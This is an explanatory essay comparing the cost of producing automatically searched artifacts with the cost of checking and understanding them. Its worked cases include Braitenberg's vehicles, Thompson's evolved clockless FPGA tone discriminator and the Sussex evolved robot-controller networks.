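# The cost of understanding AI-generated artifacts compared with the cost of producing them

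## What is being compared: producing, checking and understanding

Automated search is any procedure that generates candidate designs and selects among them by a score. It includes genetic algorithms, which breed designs in imitation of natural selection, the gradient training that sets the connection strengths of neural networks, and AI agents that write and test code. Such a search can produce a circuit, a robot controller, a program or a proof that works, though even the people who ran the search can't explain how. A well-known early example is an electronic circuit that a genetic algorithm produced in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. Biologists face a related difficulty with nervous systems, which evolved by natural selection and so have no design documents. The questions are whether explaining such things takes more work than producing them, and whether the gap widens as they get larger.

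### Three costs

Production cost is the time, computing and labour needed to obtain a working artifact. Checking cost is what it takes to establish that the artifact meets a stated requirement, without explaining how. Understanding cost is what it takes to explain which parts do what and to predict the artifact's behaviour under new conditions from that explanation.

A person can check that a quartz wristwatch keeps good time without understanding how it works. The owner sets it by a time signal, wears it for a month and compares it with the signal again. If the requirement is accuracy to within fifteen seconds a month and the watch is two seconds out, it passes. The check takes a few minutes of attention and doesn't require opening the case, but it doesn't tell the owner how the watch would behave in a freezer. Someone who knows that a vibrating crystal keeps the time, and that its frequency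 shifts with temperature, can predict that the watch will run slow there and can name the part responsible. Complexity theory formally distinguishes finding an answer from checking one, but a person can do both and still have no explanation.

An explanation is required to predict behaviour under new conditions because fitting the data already in hand is too easy. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. It distinguishes an explanation's accuracy, the probability it gives to data the explainer already had, from its fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data gathered afterwards. It also requires a step-by-step causal chain and testable predictions. The paper cites a case in which two research teams gave apparently valid explanations of the same network that relied on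 contradictory mechanisms. The cost of understanding therefore includes ruling out rival explanations, and it is hard to say in advance when that work is finished, whereas a search that produces an artifact can stop when the score is high enough.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI systems are "harder to understand than to build" may mean any of three things. The level claim is that understanding a given artifact costs more than producing it. The growth claim is that the cost of understanding artifacts rises faster than the cost of producing them as they get larger. The budget claim is that understanding an artifact costs more than anyone will pay.

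None of the three claims (level, growth and budget) implies the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design of *n* parts takes 10*n* hours to produce and *n*²/100 hours to understand. At 100 parts, production takes 1,000 hours and understanding takes 100, so the level claim is false. At 1,000 parts both take 10,000 hours, and at 10,000 parts understanding takes ten times as long as production. The growth claim is true throughout, because understanding time grows faster than production time. If understanding always took ten times as long as production, the level claim would be true at every size but the growth claim would be false. The budget claim depends on who is paying and why. A regulator might fund a million hours on one aircraft controller and nothing on a thousand phone apps. Comparisons over time can also mislead. When a better AI model halves the cost of producing a program,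 the ratio of understanding cost to production cost doubles, even though the program is no harder to understand.

Discussions of producing and understanding also mix in checking. In an essay on what he calls the AI asymmetry problem, the software researcher Martin Monperrus observes that a competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, while a language model writes as many in seconds. Human reviewers cannot keep up, so he concludes that machines should do the reviewing too. His argument concerns the cost of checking. An automated reviewer that correctly approved good code and rejected bad code would leave the cost of understanding that code unchanged.

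### Braitenberg's law

The classic statement of the level claim is the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". He drew it from a series of increasingly complex imaginary machines, which he described in his book *Vehicles* (1984). *Braitenberg Vehicles* (1998), a programmer's page about a simulator for the machines, explains the law as meaning that it is much harder to guess a machine's internal structure from its behaviour than to create a structure that produces the behaviour.

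Vehicle 2 has a sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor controls one motor, whose speed is proportional to the sensor's reading. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson explain this design in *From Bricks to Brains* (2010) before building one out of Lego. The builder then only has to choose which sensor to connect to which motor. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 8 and the right sensor 5. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster than the right, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light on its sensors fades. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, and speeds up as the readings rise, until it hits the lamp.

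As Smart recounts in *Planet Braitenberg* (2020), Braitenberg expected people to call the uncrossed vehicle a coward and the crossed one aggressive. Both behaviours come from two wires, and swapping them turns the coward into the aggressor. An observer who starts from the words "coward" and "aggressive" will look for parts that recognise lamps, class them as threats or targets, and choose between flight and attack, but the vehicles have no such parts.

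Braitenberg wrote, "When we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity." Part of the mistake is leaving out the mechanism's surroundings. Dawson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that followed a moving light while its pen drew a winding line on paper. An analyst who ignored the light could write a program that reproduced the line turn by turn, but the program would be long and would attribute every bend to the machine itself. It would fit that one line and fail on the next, when the light took a different path.

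Different internal mechanisms can produce the same outward behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which mechanism is present. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001), a set of notes for a robotics course at Brown University, adds that it is hard to explain exactly how a mechanism produces the observed behaviour even when the program or wiring diagram is available.

Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, tested this on a real Vehicle 2 whose design they knew. They built a Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors and routed the signals through a dish of living cortical neurons. A decoding program used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired to work out which side the nearest obstacle was on, and steered the robot away. The researchers then played a neurophysiologist with a different theory, that the information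 lies in the total number of spikes across the whole network from moment to moment, regardless of which neurons produce them. They trained a classifier on those totals, and on data held back from training it identified the side of the stimulus with an accuracy of about 0.9, even though the theory is wrong about how the robot works. They asked how many physiologists would keep looking for another explanation after a result like that.

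One of the paper's reviewers replied that a well-chosen experiment could separate the two theories, which seems right for this robot. Scrambling the order of firing while preserving the totals should make the robot crash, and the wrong theory doesn't predict that. But somebody has to think of the rival theory first, then design the experiment and pay for it. All of this is part of the cost of understanding, and a researcher who stops at 0.9 avoids that cost but gets the wrong answer.

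Braitenberg's law is only suggestive evidence for the level claim, because his vehicles are thought experiments and he did not measure how long anyone took to invent or analyse them. The law also compares different tasks, since an inventor may use any mechanism that produces the behaviour, while an analyst has to find the one that is there. *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi's review of the book, takes some encouragement from the law, because if analysts habitually overestimate the complexity of what they study, natural mechanisms may not be too complicated to understand.

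A bigger limitation for automated search is that Braitenberg's inventor understands the vehicle from having wired it. The philosopher Giambattista Vico argued more generally in the early eighteenth century that people can understand only what they have made. Someone who runs an automated search obtains the artifact without having made the choices inside it, and then faces the same uphill analysis as anyone else, though usually with complete access to the internal parts, which biologists seldom have.

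### Dividing a system into parts

How hard a system is to understand depends a good deal on whether the analyst can study its parts a few at a time. A functional decomposition is an explanation that divides a system into parts, each with its own role. According to Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, scientists usually arrive at one by breaking the system into simpler components, breaking its activity into simpler activities, and then trying to match activities to components. Zednik uses "functional decomposition" only for the second of these steps. His example is how mammals see edges. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and macaques and sorted the cells by what they responded to. Marr and Hildreth later showed that a system could find edges by blurring an image and then locating the points where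 brightness changes most sharply, and that pairs of Hubel and Wiesel's "simple cells" could locate those points.

A hypothetical example shows how much work such a division can save. A system of 1,000 parts has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairwise interactions. The same parts could instead be grouped into 100 modules of ten, with each part affecting the rest of the system only through what its module does as a whole. Each module would have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 internal pairs, or 4,500 in total, and the modules would form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs with one another. That leaves 9,450 interactions to examine, about one fifty-third of the original number.

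Nesting the modules also changes how fast the number of pairs grows. If every ten parts form a module, every ten modules form a larger module, and so on, a system of 1,000 parts has 111 modules of all sizes. Each has 45 internal pairs, for a total of 4,995. At 10,000 parts, the nested system has 49,995 pairs and the unsealed one has 49,995,000. The tenfold increase in size multiplies the nested count by about ten and the unsealed count by about a hundred. If production cost rises roughly in line with the number of parts, the growth claim could be true of tangled designs but false of nested ones.

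The arithmetic underestimates the work of understanding modular systems, because real modules interact with one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions between their subsystems are weak but cannot be ignored. The arithmetic is also only a rough guide to tangled systems. Most of the possible pairs of parts may not interact, though the analyst still has to find out which do, and some effects may depend on three or more parts together.

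Human designers build in modules because they need to share work among people, replace a broken part without disturbing the others, and keep track of what they are doing. *Chapter 8*, a University of Colorado summary of Simon's essay, retells his parable about the last of these needs. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, assemble watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus has to start again after every call, while Hora, who builds subassemblies of ten, 111 of them to a watch, loses only the one he is working on. Simon thought the lesson also applied to evolution, because complex forms can evolve from simple ones much more readily when there are stable intermediate forms.

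### What a search scored on performance produces

A genetic algorithm searches for good designs by mutating and recombining a population of them and keeping those that score best on a measure called the fitness function. Another of Simon's examples shows why this can work. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly would need 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to 500. A useful fitness function gives similar feedback by scoring a half-right design better than one that is entirely wrong.

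Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks small enough to follow in detail. Each network took an eight-pixel image as input and indicated whether a pattern of interest appeared on both the left half and the right half. Fitness was the share of the 256 possible images that the network classified correctly. Each run started with 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. To choose a parent, the program picked two networks at random and took the better one. It then mutated the offspring, with a 20 per cent chance of adding a connection, the same chance of removing one, and small changes to connection strengths. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible networks. The best of more than two billion randomly generated networks classified 62 of the 256 images correctly, whereas the evolutionary search routinely reached 93 per cent or more.

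The task can be solved by judging the left half and the right half separately, then combining the answers. In fifty runs that selected for performance alone, no winning network kept the left and right inputs in separate modules. In fifty more, Clune and colleagues also selected for short total wiring, and 56 per cent of the winners separated them. The researchers then searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and wiring length, and found modular and non-modular networks that performed perfectly. These networks have the same performance score, so selecting for performance alone does not favour the modular ones. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that, without a penalty on connections, networks also did not evolve a nested, hierarchical structure, even when the task was hierarchical.

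These results count against the hope that evolution will produce Hora's subassemblies on its own, but they don't show that evolved designs must be tangled. A penalty for wiring was enough to change the outcome, and it did not hurt performance. The median winner scored 100 per cent with the penalty and 98 per cent without it. When the researchers changed the question from "both halves" to "either half", networks evolved under the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65. Clune and colleagues add that modular networks are easier to understand. That is plausible given the interaction count, but they measured modularity, not how much effort it takes to explain a network.

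### Four questions for each case

For any artifact of this kind, one can ask how much effort it took to produce, check and understand, and what remained unexplained. The eight-pixel networks are an example. Scoring one network on all 256 images took about 0.0013 seconds, so a run of 25 million scorings comes to about nine hours of computing, plus the labour of writing the program. Checking the winner took another 0.0013 seconds and covered every possible image. With forty pixels, there would be about a trillion possible images, and the same check would take two months. There is no figure for the effort of understanding the networks. Sorting the winners into modular and tangled ones did not explain how any particular tangled network reached its answers.

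Researchers seldom publish the hours they spent explaining an artifact, so a comparison has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many people worked on a partial explanation, for how many years, and how much of the artifact's behaviour it covers.

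## An evolved circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved the tone-detecting circuit in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain how it worked. Their papers describe both the evolutionary search and the analysis in detail, so a reader can compare the two.

### The chip and the task

Engineers set the circuitry of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) by loading configuration bits into the chip's memory, and can change it by loading new ones. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with an array of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, or act as a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals depending on a third. In his set-up, cells exchanged signals only with their four immediate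 neighbours, though a cell could also pass a neighbour's signal straight across while computing something else. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the array and fixed where the signal entered and left. Configuring this corner takes 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² settings.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. A square wave alternates between a high and a low voltage, so the slower tone stays high for 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) at a time and the faster one for 50. Ideally the output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

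Telling the tones apart is easy with a clock. As Davidson explained in *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), a *New Scientist* article, a human designer would count clock ticks between the peaks of the wave and find ten times as many for the slower tone. Thompson supplied neither a clock nor the external resistors and capacitors that engineers otherwise use for timing. A signal crosses one of the chip's cells in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long as anything a cell does by itself. Many people told him, or at least thought, that 100 cells could not tell the tones apart.

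### Why a digital chip without a clock is an analogue system

A logic gate on the XC6216 consists of a few transistors that together act as a powerful amplifier. For most inputs, its output moves quickly to one of two extreme voltages, which digital designers treat as 1 and 0. The output passes through intermediate voltages on the way, but these do no harm in an ordinary digital chip because designers restrict feedback. Where a gate's output loops back to affect its own input, they let the loop act only at particular instants, usually the ticks of a clock, by which time every gate has reached an extreme. Designers who follow this rule can ignore voltages and reason in 1s and 0s.

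Thompson did not impose the rule, so a feedback loop in one of his circuits could pass a still-changing voltage back to its own input at any moment. The circuit's behaviour then depended on the exact delay of each gate, stray electrical effects between neighbouring parts, and the temperature, none of which appear in a diagram of 1s and 0s. The transistors were the same as in any other XC6216, but a digital description of what they did could now be wrong.

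### The search

The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, tested it and scored it. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. The algorithm recombined pairs of parents 70 per cent of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

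For each test, a tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, giving a reading *i*. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |

where *k*₁ is about 1/30,731 and *k*₂ about 1/30,528. A circuit scores well if its average output for one tone is far from its average output for the other, and the absolute value means that it doesn't matter which tone gets the high voltage. Thompson chose the two constants by trial so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the search got stuck on these useless copying circuits. In earlier experiments he had scored only whether the output was above or below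 the threshold between 0 and 1, and those had failed. The graded voltage score worked like the clicking dials of Simon's safe, because it rewarded very small improvements.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. Later circuits lost this behaviour, and around generation 2,550 the best ones were producing waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By generation 2,800, the polarity had reversed, with a low output for the slow tone and a high one for the fast. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. It switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay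 he could see on an oscilloscope.

Each test took five seconds, so fifty tests a generation for 5,000 generations comes to 1.25 million seconds, or a little over 14 days. Thompson reported that the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

### Finding the parts that mattered

Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, and found that about half of the cells could have no influence on it. He then wrote a program to look for parts that could have an influence but didn't. It picked a cell at random, clamped it (forced it to put out a constant 0 or 1), and tested the circuit for longer than the evolutionary tests had lasted. If performance held up, the program left the clamp on and moved to another cell. Biologists call this a lesion experiment, in which they disable a part and see what behaviour is lost.

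The program's tests missed the effect of clamping some cells in the top-left corner because each cell mattered so little individually, but clamping all of them did noticeable damage. Thompson checked these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for occasional spikes. He ended with a working core of 32 cells. A few of the cells he could not clamp without harm had no path by which they could affect the output, and he shaded these grey in his diagram.

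Clamping showed which cells the circuit needed, but not how they measured time. In late 1997 Thompson told Davidson that he didn't have "the faintest idea" how the circuit worked. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, wrote that finding out exactly "may well be impossible", because measuring instruments could not reach the inside of the chip and simulators could not reproduce everything the silicon did. He added that such an analysis might waste time if it led only to speculation. In response, he built a board of about 1,500 switches on which researchers could evolve new circuits and measure them at any point.

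### How the circuit measures a pulse

Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit anyway. They warned that an evolved system may not divide clearly into parts with distinct functions, so they asked narrower questions, mainly about whether an engineer could rely on the circuit, rather than trying to "understand" it in general.

They also listed techniques for analysis, some closer to neuroscience than to electronics. An analyst can probe internal signals, or put the circuit under abnormal conditions by heating it, changing its supply voltage, altering the input or replacing parts. Standard circuit theory may explain some portions even when the whole is intractable. Simulating the circuit, or rebuilding it from different components, shows how far it depends on the original hardware. Chips of this kind draw more current when their internal voltages are changing, so power consumption reveals activity,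 and a radio receiver can sometimes pick up the same activity from outside. The analyst can also study the final circuit's ancestors, which may show a mechanism more plainly because later generations had not yet refined it, and slightly different circuits in the same population, which may share the mechanism.

They first assumed, provisionally, that the gates behaved digitally, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, which they labelled A, B and C, and several feedback loops of the kind that digital designers avoid. In many of the gates, a single input can determine the output. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever either input is 0. When the tone goes high, it fixes the output of the first of these gates, which fixes the next, and so on until every feedback loop in A and B is broken. All the gates in A and B stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplies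 the circuit's output, is built around a multiplexer. While the tone is high, the multiplexer selects its own earlier output, fed back after about 9 nanoseconds, so it normally holds its value.

According to the diagram, the circuit does nothing for nearly all the time the tone is high. Thompson and Layzell had also noticed that the output changed only when the tone dropped from high to low. They tried single pulses, which the search had never used as a test. A short pulse sent the output high, and further short pulses left it there. A single long pulse sent it low. The output took its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The gaps between pulses could be any length, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after each pulse.

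The circuit was therefore responding to the length of a pulse during which, as far as anyone could tell, nothing in it had been happening. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They measured the power supply and found that consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin. This sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity.
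- They designed a small detector out of two spare cells to catch voltage spikes too brief to show up at an outside pin. It caught none in any of the loops during a pulse.

Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit, varying the delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. The simulated circuit came to rest within a few tens of nanoseconds, as expected, but it never told the pulses apart. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them. The rebuilt circuit didn't work either, and it too was inactive during the pulse.

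The evolutionary record was more helpful. The researchers went back through the run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse ended, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use. The logic diagram therefore could not explain why only the later circuit could tell pulses apart.

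### What they explained and what they did not

The final circuit keeps the ancestor's trick and adds to it. When a pulse ends, the loops in part A are released and begin to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady high or low output, which part C holds until the next pulse ends. This stage depends heavily on how long signals take to travel from A to B and C. Thompson and Layzell understood it in detail and reproduced it in simulation.

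They did not find out what makes part A start in one way rather than the other. Something in the silicon changes slowly during the pulse, while no gate is switching, and its state when the pulse ends determines how the oscillation starts. They ruled out circulating spikes, gates hovering between 0 and 1, the chip warming itself, and beats (the slow rhythm produced by two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency). They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance gradually charges or discharges, but could not confirm it.

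The signal delays explain the grey cells, now the best-known part of the story. Davidson reported that five cells served "no logical purpose" and that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, also includes Thompson's assumption that disconnected elements would have no effect. In the original experiments, Thompson clamped the cells rather than removing them, and clamping one of those in the top-left corner caused only occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, but two active signals passed through that cell. Thompson and Layzell found that every grey cell lay on or next to the path of the signals from A to B and C. Varying the delays on those paths in simulation had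 a similar effect to interfering with the grey cells. The cells fine-tune the timing of signals that pass beside or through them, and the main unexplained behaviour is in part A.

Even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly with no outside cause. The evolutionary search tested each design for only five seconds, so it could not have detected this. But the analysis showed that in Thompson's circuit every high half-cycle of the tone forces the gates back to a stable state, a thousand times a second for the slow tone and ten thousand for the fast one. Oddities in the dynamics therefore can't build up over hours or days. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, even though they didn't know how part A registers the length of a pulse. Their argument doesn't cover ageing of the chip or changes in its surroundings,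 which could alter the unidentified effect itself.

### Dependence on one chip and one room

Thompson tested the finished circuit at three temperatures. At 31.2 °C, about the temperature at which it had evolved, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered from one voltage to the other, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. When he warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the pattern shifted along the frequency scale, so that one of the two test tones fell just inside the flickering range. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it had been exposed to during evolution and got gradually worse outside it, whereas a conventional digital circuit usually works unchanged until it is near its limit and then fails outright.

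He also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. At five seconds a test, those generations would have taken about seven hours. Layzell later wrote that the circuit "failed to work" in another region or on another chip. That is true if working means producing flawless output, but Thompson and Layzell described its performance on a second chip as degraded. Either way, a few hours of further search repaired the fault without anyone having to find out how the new silicon differed.

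Thompson then made robustness part of the search. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware*, their review of the field, that he let the final population evolve further on five FPGAs held at extremes of temperature, supply voltage and other conditions, and that the circuits became robust in four cases out of five. In another experiment, Thompson and Layzell tested circuits under a similar range of conditions and added a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and an ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, which no simulation had done for the first circuit. Requiring a design to work on many chips makes it less likely to rely on the peculiarities of one, and it was such peculiarities that had defeated the analysis of the first circuit.

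An evolved circuit can also depend on things outside the chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes one such case. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the circuit had no internal loops producing the required frequency, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). It acted as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the oscilloscope. An analyst with a perfect wiring diagram would have found no oscillator, because the signal came from outside the circuit, just as an analyst who ignored the moving light could not explain the winding line drawn by Dawson's robot.

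Work of this kind on FPGAs largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Manufacturers of later chips kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret, but other engineers eventually worked out the format of a cheap one, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the iCE40 to test whether evolved circuits still depended on the individual chip. They first loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four iCE40s, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then evolved a clockless oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour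 returned as the chip cooled. The circuit's dependence on the hardware was, if anything, worse than that of Thompson's circuit, though it was also less steady to begin with, its frequency varying by as much as 100 Hz even on the original chip.

Other researchers have repeated the tone experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) presents a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40, using a set-up that could load new designs more than 130 times as fast as earlier ones. *Evolution in Materio* describes an attempt loosely based on Thompson's, using a different physical material and tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some runs failed and at least one succeeded. Tone discrimination without a clock is therefore not limited to Thompson's original chip, though these results don't show that the new circuits measure time in the same way.

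### Weeks of search, months of analysis

Thompson was busy with another project while the search ran, so he counted the search as taking no human time. His figure leaves out the time spent building the electronics between the computer and the chip and trying scoring rules that failed, and he recorded no hours for either. Checking the result against the original requirement took five seconds of test tones, or a few minutes at the oscilloscope for someone worried about rare spikes.

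Thompson and Layzell did not report how many hours the analysis took. Gordon and Bentley write of "months", without saying whether they mean full-time work or calendar time. The circuit was in print in 1996 and still unexplained in January 1998, but that interval doesn't measure the effort, because Thompson and Layzell were also doing other things. The best available comparison is that evolving the circuit took an unattended desktop computer two or three weeks, while analysing it took two specialists some months and left the first step of the mechanism unknown.

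This supports the level claim for Thompson's circuit, even allowing for the vagueness of "months" and the unrecorded hours spent producing it. But the circuit is a favourable case. Thompson and Layzell chose to analyse it because it was probably the strangest anyone had reported, and some of their effort went into methods later analysts could reuse.

The analysts worked out the circuit's tangled feedback loops but got stuck where its behaviour depended on physical effects that no probe could reach and no simulator included. Thompson had earlier evolved a slow oscillator, also without a clock, in a simulation of 100 logic gates. Layzell reports that analysis did identify that oscillator's mechanism, a beat between two fast oscillations. In a simulation, an analyst can read the value of every signal at every moment, so the difficulty of understanding the tone circuit may be a poor guide to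 artifacts that exist entirely as software.

A single analysis of a 100-cell circuit gives no evidence about the growth claim. Layzell estimated that a circuit using the whole XC6216 would need roughly 200,000 configuration bits, over a hundred times as many as Thompson's. He expected the main difficulty at that size to be devising a task and a score that would lead the search to a working design, so producing the circuit would also take more effort.

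## Robot controllers produced by artificial evolution

A few years before Thompson and Layzell's work, another group at the University of Sussex evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot. The group could read every signal in these networks, whereas Thompson and Layzell could not reach the inside of their chip with a probe. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) explained two of the networks unit by unit, so as not to leave them as "magic black boxes".

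### A robot that finds the centre of a room

The simulated robot is a cylinder with two drive wheels, each of which can stop or run forwards or backwards at half or full speed. It has bumpers and whiskers that detect contact, and two light sensors. It usually starts near the wall of an empty round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, so the light reaching each sensor depends on the robot's position and direction. The search set the wiring of the network, where the light sensors pointed and how wide an angle they covered.

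Units in the network pass numbers between 0 and 1 to one another. An excitatory connection adds the sender's output to the receiver's input. While an inhibitory connection is active, the receiver's excitatory output is zero. Each unit also adds a little random noise to its input. All connections have the same strength and delay, so two networks can differ only in how many units they have and which units connect to which.

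The score for one test was

fitness = sum over all time steps *t* of exp(−*s* × *r*(*t*)²)

where *r*(*t*) is the robot's distance from the centre. A time step at the exact centre adds 1, and the constant *s* is large enough that a time step near the wall adds almost nothing. Each network had eight tests, and only the worst of the eight counted, so a lucky starting position could not save a poor design. The formula does not mention light.

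Cliff and colleagues ran eight populations of 60 networks for 100 generations. Each population took about 24 hours on one Sun workstation. That works out at 48,000 tests, or one every 1.8 seconds. In a typical batch of eight, three to five populations improved only moderately on random networks, and the rest came close to the maximum score. The researchers named the winners of the two best populations C1 and C2.

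### Explaining C1

C1 has 15 units, and it is hard to tell how it works from its wiring diagram. The analysts began by deleting units that could have no effect, such as one with no outgoing connections. They suspected that many of these were left over from earlier generations, when they had been useful. They then recorded the activity of every unit, along with the robot's speed, heading and light readings, while it crossed the arena. Units that stayed inactive throughout presumably dealt only with collisions, so the analysts set them aside too. Eleven units remained. Some had started out as inputs for the touch sensors, but evolution had turned them into relays for visual signals.

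The noise made it hard to see which units rose and fell together, so Cliff and colleagues switched it off inside the network. The robot performed nearly as well without it, and its path now fell into distinct phases. They point out that biologists who study animal nervous systems cannot do this. They then redrew the diagram without the original division into input, hidden and output units.

The redrawn network depends on unit 2, which works as a switch. At the start, the sensors receive a lot of light, which excites unit 2. Unit 2 vetoes unit 12, while unit 11 drives the robot in a tight turn. When the turn brings the dark wall into view, the light falls and unit 2 stops vetoing unit 12. Unit 12 comes on for a moment and excites units 13 and 14, which swing the robot the other way. The light then rises, and unit 2 vetoes unit 12 again. Unit 14 goes off, but unit 13 excites itself and stays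 on. Units 11 and 13 together produce a wide turn that carries the robot to the centre.

At the centre, the dark walls fill more of the sensors' field of view, so the light readings drop. Unit 2 releases unit 12, which excites unit 14, and with units 11 to 14 all active the robot spins on the spot. The light is almost the same across a small zone around the centre, so the readings cannot guide the robot to the exact middle. But unit 11 occasionally cuts out briefly, and the spinning robot drifts a little. This makes it more likely to pass over the highest-scoring point than if it stayed just inside the edge of the zone. If it drifts out of the zone, it resumes the wide turn.

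This explanation identifies which parts do what and can be used to predict C1's behaviour in new conditions. For example, the brightness at the centre depends on the height of the walls relative to the width of the floor, so C1 should have trouble in an arena of different proportions. Cliff and colleagues noted this dependence but did not report testing it, and they did not disable unit 2 to see whether the robot failed as expected. They did raise the internal noise to eight times the level used during evolution, and C1 still approached the centre.

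### C2 and the problem of many mechanisms

C2 also moves smoothly to the centre and stays there, though it drives backwards and finishes in tight circles rather than a spin. Its sensors point 60 degrees to either side of the robot's centre line, compared with 6 degrees for C1. C2 steers by its right sensor alone, because the left sensor feeds a unit that can influence the others only by vetoing them, and that unit's input never gets high enough to trigger a veto.

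Cliff and colleagues simplified the rest of the diagram by replacing each unit that only passed on one other unit's signal at half strength with a connection of weight 0.5 and twice the usual delay. They also replaced each pair of parallel connections with a single connection of weight 2. In the simplified diagram, enough light on the right sensor makes unit 1 veto unit 15, and the robot turns tightly. Away from the centre, turning reduces the light, which lifts the veto, so the robot travels in a straight line broken by brief turns. At the centre, the light stays high enough for the robot to keep turning.

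Both populations started from random networks and were evaluated with the same score, yet C2 produces the same behaviour as C1 without anything that corresponds to C1's switch. The techniques that worked on C1 also worked on C2, but the explanation of C1 did not apply to it. Another run of the search takes another day of computing and may produce a network that an analyst has to explain from the beginning.

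Some parts recur across evolved networks, so an analyst who has worked out how one operates can recognise it in the next network. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, found that nearly all the successful networks they studied contained at least one "generator unit", a unit with three or more excitatory loops back to itself. A signal halves each time it passes through a unit, so three loops multiply it by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on every cycle. The noise averages zero, but the output cannot fall below zero, so upward fluctuations grow until the output reaches its maximum of 1. It then stays there, because even the most negative noise, −0.1, leaves 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, still above the maximum. The unit therefore supplies a constant signal without any input, typically to keep a wheel turning.

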